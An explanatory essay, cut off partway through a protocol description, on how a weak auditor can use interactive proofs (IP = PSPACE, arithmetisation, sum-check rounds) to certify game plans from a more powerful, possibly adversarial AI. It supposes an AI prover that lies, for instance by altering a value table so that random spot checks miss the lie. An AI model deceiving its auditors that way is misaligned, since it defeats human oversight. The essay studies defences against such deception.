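# Can a weaker verifier certify the game plan of a powerful, possibly adversarial AI?

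## The question and the ideas it rests on

In an interactive proof, a party with little computing power questions a much more powerful party that it does not trust, then accepts or rejects that party's claim. Computer scientists introduced the idea in the 1980s to study which mathematical claims a modest computer can check. AI safety researchers have since taken it up because AI systems now produce arguments, code and plans that the people relying on them could not have produced and often cannot follow.

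In an undated project note, *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans*, Stephan Wäldchen asks whether an AI that is more powerful than a human auditor, and may be working against them, can convince the auditor that a plan is valid, even in a complex environment. He sets aside several complications of real plans and assumes that the auditor knows exactly how the environment works and cares only about the result up to some finite time. Under those assumptions, the plan is a plan for a game, meaning any situation with fixed rules, opponents or chance, and a defined way to win.

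### Checking is easier than finding

Wäldchen starts from the idea that recognising a correct proof is easier than coming up with one. His example is formal mathematics. A formal system such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory consists of axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and rules for deriving one statement from others. An AI that has proved a theorem can write the proof out as a list of intermediate statements, each with the rule that yields it, until everything leads back to the axioms. The auditor checks the list line by line. She doesn't need to know how the AI found the proof or what its motives were, because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it.

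Wäldchen credits the physicist Max Tegmark with raising the point recently. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is far harder than confirming that an object is a needle. He estimates that a 300-line program can check a proof.

In an extreme case from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Two organisations from the Lean community certified it within a day, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent proof checkers on an inert export of the proof,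 so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The certification did not require anyone to understand the proof, and the mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully does, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### A plan with an opponent in it

Some plans are as easy to check as a formal proof. If an AI offers a route through a maze, the auditor can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. A list of moves is enough there because nothing in the maze reacts. Against an opponent, a list of moves works only if the opponent happens to make the replies the list assumes. A winning plan must have an answer to every reply the opponent might make, so it has to be a strategy, which is a rule that gives a player's move in every position the player may face.

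The number of possible positions grows quickly with the length of a game. Suppose two players alternate for 20 turns, with 10 choices at each turn. There are 10 positions after one turn, 100 after two, and 10²⁰ at the end, if we count different orders of play separately. A computer that examined a billion final positions a second would need more than three thousand years to examine them all. A strategy fixes one player's moves, so only the opponent's ten turns remain open, but that still leaves 10¹⁰ (ten billion) lines of play. In a game of 40 turns, a strategy leaves 10²⁰ lines. Writing out what happens in each of them would give the auditor a complete proof, but one far too long for her to read.

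### Questions the prover cannot foresee

The auditor can solve this problem by asking randomly chosen questions. In the standard terminology, the verifier is the trusted party with little computing power that decides whether to accept the claim, and the prover is the powerful, untrusted party that tries to convince the verifier.

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give an everyday example. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste, and Arthur doubts it. She turns her back while he pours the two drinks into unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. She then tastes both and tells him which is which, and they do this 50 times. If she can taste the difference, she gets every round right. Otherwise she has an even chance of guessing each round correctly, and the probability that she gets all 50 right is 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion. Arthur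 does not need to taste the difference himself. If Marla can't taste it either, being much cleverer than Arthur does not help her, because she cannot work out his random choices by reasoning.

A protocol of this kind needs two properties, which Arora and Barak define for a verifier that runs in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the length of the input):

- Completeness: if the claim is true, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
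- Soundness: if the claim is false, every prover, whatever it does, makes the verifier accept with probability at most 1/3.

The prover that completeness requires is called the honest prover, and it follows the protocol. The fractions are a convention, because the verifier can repeat the exchange and take the majority outcome, which makes the probability of error shrink exponentially with the number of repetitions.

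The cup test closely resembles an interactive proof that two graphs differ. Graphs are networks of points and connecting lines, and two graphs count as the same if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by writing down the renumbering. Showing that they differ is harder, and nobody knew a short written certificate for it when Arora and Barak wrote, but an interactive proof can do it easily. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its numbering, and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. After twenty rounds, a prover making a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of having guessed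 correctly every time.

Both examples depend on the coin tosses. If the verifier picked its questions by a fixed rule, the prover could work them out beforehand and hand over the whole conversation as a document. Interaction would then have no advantage over a written certificate.

Soundness also gives the word "adversarial" an exact meaning, because it covers every possible prover. The AI may send any message, and the bound on accepting a false claim must hold even if the AI knows the verifier's full procedure, has unlimited computing power, and adapts each answer to everything said before. The argument therefore assumes nothing about the AI's training or goals. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) explains that the verifier need not trust the machine it is talking to, or even know what machine it is, so long as it can trust its own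 coin tosses.

The guarantee depends on the verifier carrying out its checks correctly, which a person may fail to do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) therefore includes human error in its model. It assumes one bound on how often a check passes a false claim and another on how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Under these assumptions, it proves that the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, however the AI answers. Longer reviews have a drawback in this model, because each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

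An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why random questions need careful design. An organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts and checks one of its J requirements, chosen at random. If the schedule has a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser would need roughly 920 random checks for a 99 per cent chance of finding it, so checking all 200 requirements would be quicker. If a game plan fails in one of its ten billion lines of play, a randomly chosen line has only a one in ten billion chance of exposing the failure. The protocol that Wäldchen relies on therefore turns the game into polynomials instead of sampling lines of play, because a single false value in the polynomials is very hard to hide.

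### How hard the claims are

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources they require, and four of its classes matter here. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual formal standard for "feasible". NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. Deciding whether a puzzle has no solution is a typical coNP problem, since a single solution would show that the answer is "no". PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

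In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), Babai tells a fable about the difficulty of verifying coNP claims. King Arthur orders his magician Merlin, who is infinitely intelligent but never trusted, to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple is fond of each other. Merlin sees that none of the 150! possible pairings, a number with 263 digits, works, and has servants carry in a diagram of each. Arthur sends him away because checking them all would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Merlin then finds 79 knights who between them care for only 78 ladies, which Arthur can check and which proves that no pairing works. Arthur next wants the knights seated so that no two neighbours fight. This is also impossible, but Merlin can find no short proof of it and goes to prison.

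Games are harder still. "I can win" means that there is a move for me such that, for every reply, there is a further move for me, and so on to the end, so "there is" and "for all" alternate as often as the players do. Fortnow and Homer (2002) explain in *A Short History of Computational Complexity* that the problems expressible with polynomially many such alternations are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A computer can decide who wins by trying the lines of play one after another, which takes a vast amount of time but requires remembering little more than the current line. Fortnow and Homer give Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, as a typical PSPACE-complete problem when the board can be any size, meaning that every other problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into it. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. Nobody has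 proved that it is larger than either, but Wäldchen, like most of the field, assumes that its hardest problems have no short written certificates.

### IP = PSPACE

The class IP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has an interactive proof with polynomially many messages. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced such proofs in 1985, contrasting proofs that one can write in a book with proofs that one can explain in class, where the listener may interrupt. Babai independently proposed a version in which the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses.

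For several years researchers expected little from the idea. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, dates the main discouraging results to 1987. In one of them, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. They proved that when every party can consult this oracle, interactive proofs do not cover all of coNP. Babai recalls thinking it plausible that IP did not include coNP.

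The reversal took a month, mostly by e-mail. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan announced that the permanent, a quantity computed from a matrix, has interactive proofs in which the verifier questions several provers separately. The permanent is hard enough to compute that such proofs then exist for everything in coNP. On 13 December Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced that a single prover is enough. By Babai's account, at least a dozen people then raced to extend the method to all of PSPACE. Adi Shamir was the first to succeed, and announced it on 26 December in a message with the subject line "IP=PSPACE". The journal version, Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* (1992), states that when randomisation and interaction are both available, the proofs that can be verified in polynomial time are exactly those that can be generated with polynomial space.

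For games, this means that if the length of play is polynomially bounded and the rules are explicit, a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a player has a winning strategy. If the player has no winning strategy, no prover can convince the verifier that one exists, except with small probability. The theorem sets no limit on how long the honest prover may compute. Its proof fails when the rules include an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives this as the main reason such results do not carry over directly to AI safety, where the oracle may be human judgement.

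Researchers who accept the theorem still disagree about what to build on it. Wäldchen proposes training a single AI to answer the random questions of a fixed verifier, with a consistency check that resembles the Bellman equation of reinforcement learning. Under that equation, a position's value equals the value of the best position one move away plus any immediate reward. Hammond and Adam-Day, in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), make the verifier a neural network too, so that it learns from the exchange. Supporters of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, want two competing AIs to argue before a weaker judge, because a protocol with two provers still works when the computation consults human judgement. Others think the main danger lies in the difference between the game and the world, which a valid certificate for a game plan does not address.

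## What a game plan claims, and when a written certificate is enough

An AI that presents a game plan might be making any of several claims. It might claim only that the player can win from the current position, without revealing how. It might supply a program that chooses the player's moves, and claim that the program beats every opponent or, in a game against chance alone, that it wins nine times in ten. In a game with several parties, it might propose a strategy for each and claim that nobody would gain by departing from theirs. Some of these claims are much harder to check than others, and for some the auditor does not need an interactive proof.

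| Claim | What remains open | Difficulty of checking, in general |
|---|---|---|
| This position is winning, in a game of polynomial length | Both players' moves | PSPACE-complete |
| This program wins against every opponent | The opponent's moves | coNP-complete |
| This program wins with probability at least p against chance alone | The random events | A counting problem, though sampling gives an approximate answer |
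| This program wins with probability at least p against an opponent and chance together | The opponent's moves and the random events, in turn | PSPACE-complete |
| These strategies form an equilibrium | Each player's possible departures from the plan | coNP-complete for two players, harder for many |

"Program" here means one that chooses each move in polynomial time.

### Winning positions and the length of play

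The standard way to write "this position is winning" is as a quantified Boolean formula, a true-or-false formula in which "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀) alternate over variables that take the values 0 and 1:

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …)

The x's encode the player's moves, the y's encode the opponent's, and φ contains the rules and the winning condition. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete.

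In *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans*, Wäldchen writes without qualification that two-player games are PSPACE-complete. That holds only if the number of moves is polynomial in the size of the game's description. He stops play at a finite time T, but T need not be polynomial. In generalised chess, played on an n by n board, a game between perfect players can last for a number of moves exponential in n. Deciding who wins is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. EXPTIME contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger. If they are right, no interactive proof with a single prover covers every position of generalised chess, although protocols with two provers who cannot communicate do.

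The auditor can avoid this difficulty by capping the number of moves herself, because generalised chess with a polynomial cap is in PSPACE. The cap must be a small number, not just one that is short to write. "The plan wins within 10⁴⁰ moves" fits on one line, but no computer could follow a game that long.

### Claims about a program

Once the AI has handed over a program, the auditor can substitute the program's answers into the formula, leaving the coNP claim that the program wins against every sequence of moves by the opponent. Winning many games does not prove this claim, but a single loss refutes it, and the auditor can replay the lost game in polynomial time, no matter who found it.

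If the program faces only chance, the claim is about a count. Suppose the game uses n coin tosses and the program wins for m of the 2ⁿ possible results, so its probability of winning is m/2ⁿ. Checking exactly whether this is at least p can be as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary formula. The auditor rarely needs that precision, however. She can toss the coins herself and run the program, without any proof from the AI. By the standard bounds on sampling error, about 140,000 simulated games are enough to distinguish a winning probability of 90 per cent from one of 89 per cent with less than a one in a thousand chance of error, however many coin tosses each game uses. She needs many more games if she cares about rare disasters. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, she would need about 4.6 billion games without a failure.

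Sampling no longer works when the game includes both an opponent and chance. To simulate a fair test, the auditor would need the opponent's best replies, which depend on future random events and the opponent's later replies to them. A computer can still work out the result with polynomial memory, by averaging over random events and taking the worst case over the opponent's moves. But Christos Papadimitriou proved in *Games Against Nature* (1985) that a game between one player and chance is in general PSPACE-complete, and once the program is fixed, the opponent is playing such a game. In the worst case, this claim is therefore no easier to check with a written program than the claim that a position is winning is to check without one.

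Wäldchen says he is not fully sure how to convert games with random events into formulas, but the classification shows that interactive proofs can still handle such games if their length is polynomial.

### Equilibria

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012) worked out how hard it is to check a proposed equilibrium when a circuit (a network of logic gates) computes the payoffs from the players' choices. A game played in turns fits this description if each strategy is a short program.

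With two players, checking whether the proposed strategies are an equilibrium is coNP-complete. One can refute the proposal by naming a player and a strategy that would give that player a higher payoff. A game with one player shows why no easier method works in general. The player can either accept a payoff of 0 or choose an input to a circuit and receive its output, 0 or 1. Accepting 0 is an equilibrium exactly when no input makes the circuit output 1, and deciding that is a typical coNP problem.

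When there are many players with two options each, the hard part is computing a player's payoff. In Schoenebeck and Vadhan's construction, one player chooses between a guaranteed payoff of ½ and the output of a circuit whose inputs are the other players' choices. The others play a coin-matching game in pairs, so at equilibrium they choose at random. Choosing the circuit is then an equilibrium exactly when the circuit outputs 1 for at least half of its inputs, and checking this requires counting those inputs. If there are many players and each has many options, both difficulties arise, because someone has to find a better strategy and then count to confirm that it is better.

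Checking becomes easier if the auditor only needs to distinguish a true equilibrium from a proposal in which some player could gain more than a fixed amount by changing strategy. She can then sample instead of counting, as she could for chance alone, but searching for a better strategy remains hard when players have many options. If each player's payoff depends on only a few other players and the game lists those payoffs in tables, she can check the whole proposal in polynomial time without help.

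An equilibrium may also guarantee less than the auditor wants. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a minimum average payoff against any opponent. With more players, or with partly shared interests, it may guarantee nothing once another player deviates, because the definition requires only that no player can earn more by changing strategy alone.

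*Rationality authority for provable rational behavior* (Dolev, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for advice of this kind. The inventor of a game, who may be biased, recommends an equilibrium and supplies a proof that it is feasible and optimal. The players adopt the advice only after standard proof checkers have verified it. Finding the equilibrium may be intractable for the players, so they are in much the same position as Wäldchen's auditor. But Dolev and colleagues rely on a proof that the adviser writes down. Even the two-player problem is coNP-complete, so some equilibria have no short written proof unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers believe.

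### Why some winning strategies have no short program

Without random events, a program reduces a PSPACE claim to a coNP claim. But a winning position may not have a winning program short enough to hand over. There is strong reason to think that some strategies that are exponentially long when written out in full have no equivalent program of polynomial size.

Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and Luu (2023) give the argument in *A Critique of Sopin's "PH = PSPACE"*. Skolem functions compute each of the player's moves from the opponent's earlier moves. Suppose every true quantified Boolean formula had Skolem functions of polynomial size.

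1. A formula would then be true exactly when there are functions of that size with which the player wins against every sequence of opposing moves.
2. Given the functions and one particular sequence, a computer can substitute them into the formula and see who wins, in polynomial time.
3. A claim with any number of alternations would therefore shrink to a claim with one: there is a program such that, for all moves of the opponent, the program wins.

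Claims of this last form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and coNP and allows one more alternation at each level. Deciding whether quantified Boolean formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so all of PSPACE would collapse to that level. Nobody has proved this impossible, but Chavrimootoo and colleagues call it shocking, and few complexity theorists expect it.

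The difficulty already arises in one-round games. *What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis?* (Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the opponent describes a graph and a number k, and the player has to reply with k points that are all connected to one another, if the graph contains them. A program that always replied correctly would solve an NP-complete problem. If every one-round game had a polynomial-size reply program, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

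Factoring gives an even simpler case. The opponent names the product of two large primes, and the player wins by naming one of them. The player has a winning reply to every such move, so the claim "this position is winning" is true. But when *A Normal Form Characterization for Efficient Boolean Skolem Function Synthesis* (2021) appeared, it was not known whether polynomial-size circuits for factoring exist. An AI could therefore be right that the position is winning without having a program to offer.

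All of this is conditional. *Presburger Functional Synthesis* (2025) explains that every one-round game has a polynomial-size reply program exactly when polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in NP. If such circuits exist, a program can insert the opponent's move into the rules and use a circuit to find a winning reply. A proof that some game has no short reply program would therefore settle the open problem of whether such circuits exist.

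Akshay and colleagues also derived a stronger bound, under which some reply programs must be exponentially large, by assuming a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis says that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, requires exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that the hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so the stronger bound has lost its support. The weaker bound, that some programs exceed every polynomial size unless the hierarchy collapses, does not depend on the hypothesis.

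The algorithm behind the refutation also bears on how hard the auditor's task is. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm counts exactly how many assignments satisfy a formula whose clauses have a fixed maximum length, in subexponential time and with polynomial memory. An auditor could use it to check both the claim that a program beats every opponent and the claim that it beats chance with a stated probability, once someone has translated them into such formulas. But subexponential time can still be far longer than polynomial time. The usual translation also adds a variable for each logic gate in the program and the rules, so for a large program the method may be no faster than trying every move the opponent could make.

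### Games that computers have solved

Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a game. For a particular board, what matters in practice is the size of the certificate. The best-known example is checkers. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but their proof required only around 10¹⁴ calculations. A proof that one side can at least draw has to cover every reply by the opponent but only one good move for that side, and it can stop at any position whose value is already known. The team had computed the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces.

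The stored part of the proof contains only about 10⁷ positions, because the complete tree would have filled tens of terabytes. A program recomputes the missing parts when a user asks for them. A weak verifier gains little from such a certificate, because she has to either repeat much of the computation or trust the people and machines that carried it out.

More recent work has not removed this problem. Hiroki Takizawa's *Othello is Solved* (2023) shows that Othello, with roughly 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw, but the proof depends on a very large number of searches by an adapted version of an existing Othello program. Markus Böck's *Strongly Solving 7×6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a table that gives the correct result for every position in Connect Four. The table took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core and occupies 89.6 gigabytes. Anyone can use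 it to play perfectly. An auditor who distrusted it could check each position's entry against the entries one move later, but the game has about 4.5 trillion positions, and testing a random few would probably miss an isolated error.

### Strategies extracted from formulas

Written certificates do better on many engineering problems. Programs that decide quantified Boolean formulas can often output a strategy along with the answer. The strategy consists of Skolem functions for the player if the formula is true, or the equivalent functions for the opponent, called Herbrand functions, if it is false. *A Normal Form Characterization for Efficient Boolean Skolem Function Synthesis* describes both as certificates that let a user verify the answer independently, without having to trust that the solver is correct or honest.

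These strategies are often short despite the worst-case results. Akshay and colleagues built an algorithm whose first phase uses a solver for ordinary logical formulas and produces only functions of polynomial size. That phase alone solved a large majority of the public test problems, most of which come from practical design tasks rather than attempts to construct a hard case. When it fails, a second phase runs, which may take exponential time and may produce exponentially large functions.

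In *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE*, Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the prover shows that it has a winning strategy without revealing the strategy. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true. An auditor deciding whether to rely on a plan would normally prefer to see it, but the system is still relevant here because it is one of the few measured examples of a machine checking winning strategies on a large set of formulas.

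Their introductory example is a game on a two-by-two grid. The player starts in the upper left cell and has to reach the lower right cell in exactly two steps. She first moves right or down. The opponent then blocks either the upper right or the lower left cell, and she makes her second move. She loses if she enters a cell after the opponent has blocked it. The claim that she can win has the form ∃x₀ ∀y ∃x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are her moves and y is the opponent's choice. It is true because she can go right and then down. When the opponent blocks a cell, she has already entered the only cell on her path that could be blocked.

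To show how the check works, the paper changes the winning condition so that the second move has to respond to the opponent. After a first move of 0, the player now wins exactly when x₁ equals y. Her strategy is therefore x₀ = 0 and x₁ = y. The opposing claim, that the opponent can always stop her, is a formula with four clauses:

(x₀ or y or x₁) and (x₀ or not y or not x₁) and (not x₀ or y or not x₁) and (not x₀ or not y or x₁)

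Substituting her strategy makes the last two clauses true and reduces the first two to "y and not y". No value of y satisfies that, so the opponent cannot stop her. The substitution turns a claim with alternating quantifiers into a claim that an ordinary formula has no solution.

The system carries out the same steps on a strategy that the prover has fixed cryptographically but not disclosed. The verifier has to confirm three things:

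- Each of the player's moves depends only on earlier moves by the opponent. In the example, x₀ has to be a constant, while x₁ may depend on y. Without this check, a prover could submit a "strategy" that reacts to moves nobody has made yet.
- The final formula really results from putting the strategy into the game.
- The final formula has no solution. The prover shows this with a resolution proof, a list of clauses in which each new clause follows from two earlier ones and the last is a contradiction.

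The system encodes every clause as a polynomial whose roots stand for the parts of the clause. It can then verify a step in the resolution proof just by checking that certain products of polynomials are equal.

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system on formulas from a 2007 competition for solvers. Out of 322 false formulas for which they had a usable strategy, the system verified 283 within about half an hour and ran out of memory on the rest. It verified about 82 per cent of the 322 within 100 seconds. But the solver had produced strategies for only 425 of the 1,136 formulas in the competition set, so the successes within 100 seconds amount to roughly 23 per cent of the whole set. The main results concern false formulas, in which the opponent has the winning strategy. Negating a formula swaps the two players, so the same method applies in principle to true formulas, but strategies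 for those led to much larger proofs, and the team could prepare only 20 of them for testing.

They also tried planning problems in which a robot rearranges blocks. A conformant plan for such a problem is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal whatever the initial state was and however the environment behaves. The verification times rose steeply with the length of the plan:

| Plan length | Time with a written strategy (seconds) | Data exchanged (megabytes) |
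|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 19 | 73 |
| 3 | 153 | 600 |
| 4 | 915 | 2,880 |
| 5 | 1,106 | 8,373 |

This agrees with the paper's summary, which gives 1,200 seconds as the limit for planning problems, but the paper's discussion of the experiment puts the strategy method's limit at three steps. The strategies in this test are Herbrand functions, which exist only for false formulas. When a formula encodes the claim that a plan of a given length exists, such a certificate proves that no plan of that length works. Games were harder still, with three formulas from a 2023 competition, for versions of tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board, taking between 6,000 and 8,200 seconds each.

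Some of this overhead comes from keeping the strategy secret, and an auditor who could read the strategy would avoid that part. But the verifier in these experiments was not weak, since prover and verifier each ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 512 gigabytes of memory.

A written strategy is also not always the best certificate. Karthikeyan and colleagues built a second method that directly verifies a proof of the formula's truth value, using resolution rules that respect the order of the moves. This took 32 seconds on one formula, compared with about 2,000 for the strategy, but about 4,000 seconds on another, compared with 22 for the strategy. The direct proof is enough if the auditor only wants to know who wins, but she needs the strategy to carry out the plan.

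Both methods require someone to find the certificate first, and both slow down roughly in proportion to its size. For written strategies, verifying the proof that the final formula has no solution usually took most of the time. So both the strategy and the proof that it always wins must be short. The interactive proof behind IP = PSPACE needs neither a short strategy nor a short proof, but Karthikeyan and colleagues decided against it because its polynomials required too much computation for realistic formulas.

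## The case for one AI answering random questions: games turned into polynomials

An auditor who uses the interactive proof behind IP = PSPACE can do without a written strategy. She needs only the rules of the game, a source of random numbers and a small program that does arithmetic. Aaronson (2008), in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, gives a bold example of what this allows. If White can force a win in chess, a super-intelligent alien could convince us of it. The alien would first turn chess into a different game, about polynomials, in which the best strategy for one of the two sides is to move at random. The auditor takes that side. She may be a poor chess player, but she can choose numbers at random as well as anyone. (The theorem applies to chess once the number of moves is capped.)

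This makes a strong case for relying on a single AI. Nobody has to build a second AI that matches the first and refuses to collude with it, or train the auditor, whose procedure is fixed and short enough to inspect. The guarantee also holds whatever the AI's goals are. In *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans*, Wäldchen adds that certification should become easier as AIs reason better, even if their plans become more complicated, because the AIs will be better at producing the polynomials. The auditor's work grows with the length of the rules and of the game, however subtle the plan is, while the AI's work can grow much faster.

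### Why ordinary spot checks fail

Suppose the AI offers a table that marks every position with 1 if the player can still force a win and with 0 if she cannot. A correct table obeys these rules:

- A final position has the value that the rules of the game give it.
- A position where the player moves has the value 1 exactly when at least one of the next positions has the value 1.
- A position where the opponent moves has the value 1 exactly when all of the next positions have the value 1.

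If every entry obeys them, the whole table is correct. The auditor cannot check every entry, but she can pick some at random and compare each with the entries one move later.

A liar can easily defeat this test. Suppose the player is losing the earlier game of 20 turns with ten choices at each turn, but whatever she does, the opponent has exactly one reply at each turn that keeps her from winning. The liar starts with the correct table and picks one line of play in which the opponent always finds that reply. It then changes every 0 along this line to 1, from the first position to the last.

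All but one of the changed entries follow the rules. Where the player moves, one of the next positions now has the value 1, as required. Where the opponent moves, the liar has changed the only 0 among the next positions, so they all have the value 1, as required. Only the entry for the final position breaks a rule, because the player has lost there under the rules of the game. The table has more than 10²⁰ entries, so a random check has less than a one in 10²⁰ chance of finding this entry. Playing the game through with random replies by the opponent raises the chance to only one in ten billion, the figure calculated earlier for a single failing line of play.

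The auditor therefore needs a way of writing the table in which one false entry changes almost all the others, and polynomials have this property. For example, suppose a four-entry table holds 1 when two bits x and y differ and 0 when they are equal. The polynomial x + y − 2xy gives these values. If a liar changes the entry for x = y = 1 from 0 to 1, the matching polynomial becomes x + y − xy. The two polynomials differ by xy, so they disagree on only one of the original four entries.

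Now let x and y be any whole numbers from 0 to 12, and calculate modulo 13, keeping only the remainder after division by 13. The polynomials then disagree whenever x and y are both nonzero, which is at 144 of the 169 points. With a larger prime in place of 13, they disagree almost everywhere. An auditor who could learn the correct value at one random point would very probably notice the change.

### From the game to a formula

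The first step is to write the claim "the player can force a win" as a quantified Boolean formula, in the form given earlier. Each move becomes a group of bits. Ten possible moves need four bits, so the game of 20 turns needs 80 variables. Four bits have 16 settings, so six of them don't correspond to any move. The formula has to handle these, for example by making whoever chooses one first lose.

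Researchers have automated this translation for many board games. Shaik and van de Pol (2023), in *Concise QBF Encodings for Games on a Grid (extended version)*, designed a small language for describing games such as Connect Four, Hex and Breakthrough, a chess-like game played only with pawns. A user lists what each move requires, what it changes and which patterns win. A program then produces a formula that is true exactly when the first player can win within a chosen number of moves. The formula states the conditions once, for an arbitrary square, so its size grows only linearly with the length of the description and the number of moves. *Positional Games and QBF* (Mayer-Eichberger and Saffidine, 2020) gives more compact formulas than earlier work for games in which players claim squares, such as tic-tac-toe and Hex, partly by treating illegal moves more carefully.

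The interactive proof concerns only the formula, so a mistake in translating the game would make the proof about a different game. Shaik and van de Pol warn that such translations are error-prone. They tested their own by extracting winning strategies from solved formulas, playing against them and watching the board. An auditor who distrusts the AI should therefore produce the formula herself or use a translator she trusts.

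### From the formula to polynomials

The next step, arithmetisation, replaces true-or-false logic by polynomials that agree with it on 0 and 1:

| Logic | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| not x | 1 − x |
| x and y | xy |
| x or y | x + y − xy |
| for all y, P(y) | P(0) × P(1) |
| there is a y with P(y) | P(0) + P(1) − P(0) × P(1) |

The last two lines follow from the ones above them, because "for all y" means that P holds for y = 0 and for y = 1, and "there is a y" means that it holds for y = 0 or for y = 1. The whole formula becomes one nested expression, whose value is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

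All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and every result is reduced modulo p. This keeps the numbers small and lets the verifier set a variable to a number such as 5, which doesn't correspond to any move in the game.

A two-move game shows the translation at work. Ann picks a bit x. Bob sees it and picks a bit y, and Ann wins if the two differ. Bob can always copy her, so Ann always loses. The claim that she can force a win is "there is an x such that, for all y, x and y differ". "Differ" means "(x and not y) or (not x and y)", which the table turns into

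x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y − x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

The last term is 0 whenever x and y are bits, because either x or 1 − x is then 0. Dropping it leaves x + y − 2xy, the polynomial from the four-entry table.

Dropping the term is an example of degree reduction. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing every power of a variable with the variable itself does not change the polynomial's value when the variables are 0 or 1. *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) gives the example x₁⁵x₂⁴ + x₁⁶ + x₁⁷x₂, which reduces to 2x₁x₂ + x₁.

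The protocol needs this step to work for long games. Each "for all" or "there is" multiplies two copies of a polynomial together and can double the degree in every remaining variable. After 80 doublings, the degree could exceed 10²⁴. As Katz points out, a verifier with limited time could not read such a polynomial, even if the AI were honest. The high degree would also help a dishonest AI, because the chance of missing a lie grows with the degree. After every quantifier, the protocol therefore reduces the degree in each variable that is still open.

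Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, writes the reduction of a polynomial P in the variable x as

(1 − x) × P(0) + x × P(1),

which is the straight line through the values of P at 0 and 1. The line can differ from P everywhere else. For example, x − x² is 0 at both 0 and 1, so it reduces to the constant 0. At x = 5, however, the original polynomial is −20, which is 6 modulo 13. The verifier is going to ask about numbers like 5, so she cannot simply take the AI's word that it has carried out a reduction properly. Each reduction has to have its own round of the protocol.

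### One round of the protocol

Katz presents a version based on a simplified proof by Alexander Shen. At any moment there is one claim on the table, that a certain expression has the value v once some of its variables have been set to particular numbers. At the start no variable has a number, and the claim is that the whole expression equals 1. Each round then removes the outermost operation:

1. The AI sends a polynomial Q in a single variable. It claims that Q is what remains when one strips off the outermost operation, leaves that operation's variable open and keeps the numbers already chosen for the others.
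2. The verifier checks that Q does not exceed the permitted degree and that it fits the current claim. For "for all", Q(0) × Q(1) must equal v. For "there is", Q(0) + Q(1) − Q(0) × Q(1) must equal v. For a degree reduction, (1 − s) × Q(0) + s × Q(1) must equal v, where s is the number that the variable had before the round.
3. If the check succeeds, the verifier picks a random number r from the field and sends it to the AI. The new claim is that the remaining expression has the value Q(r) when the variable equals r.

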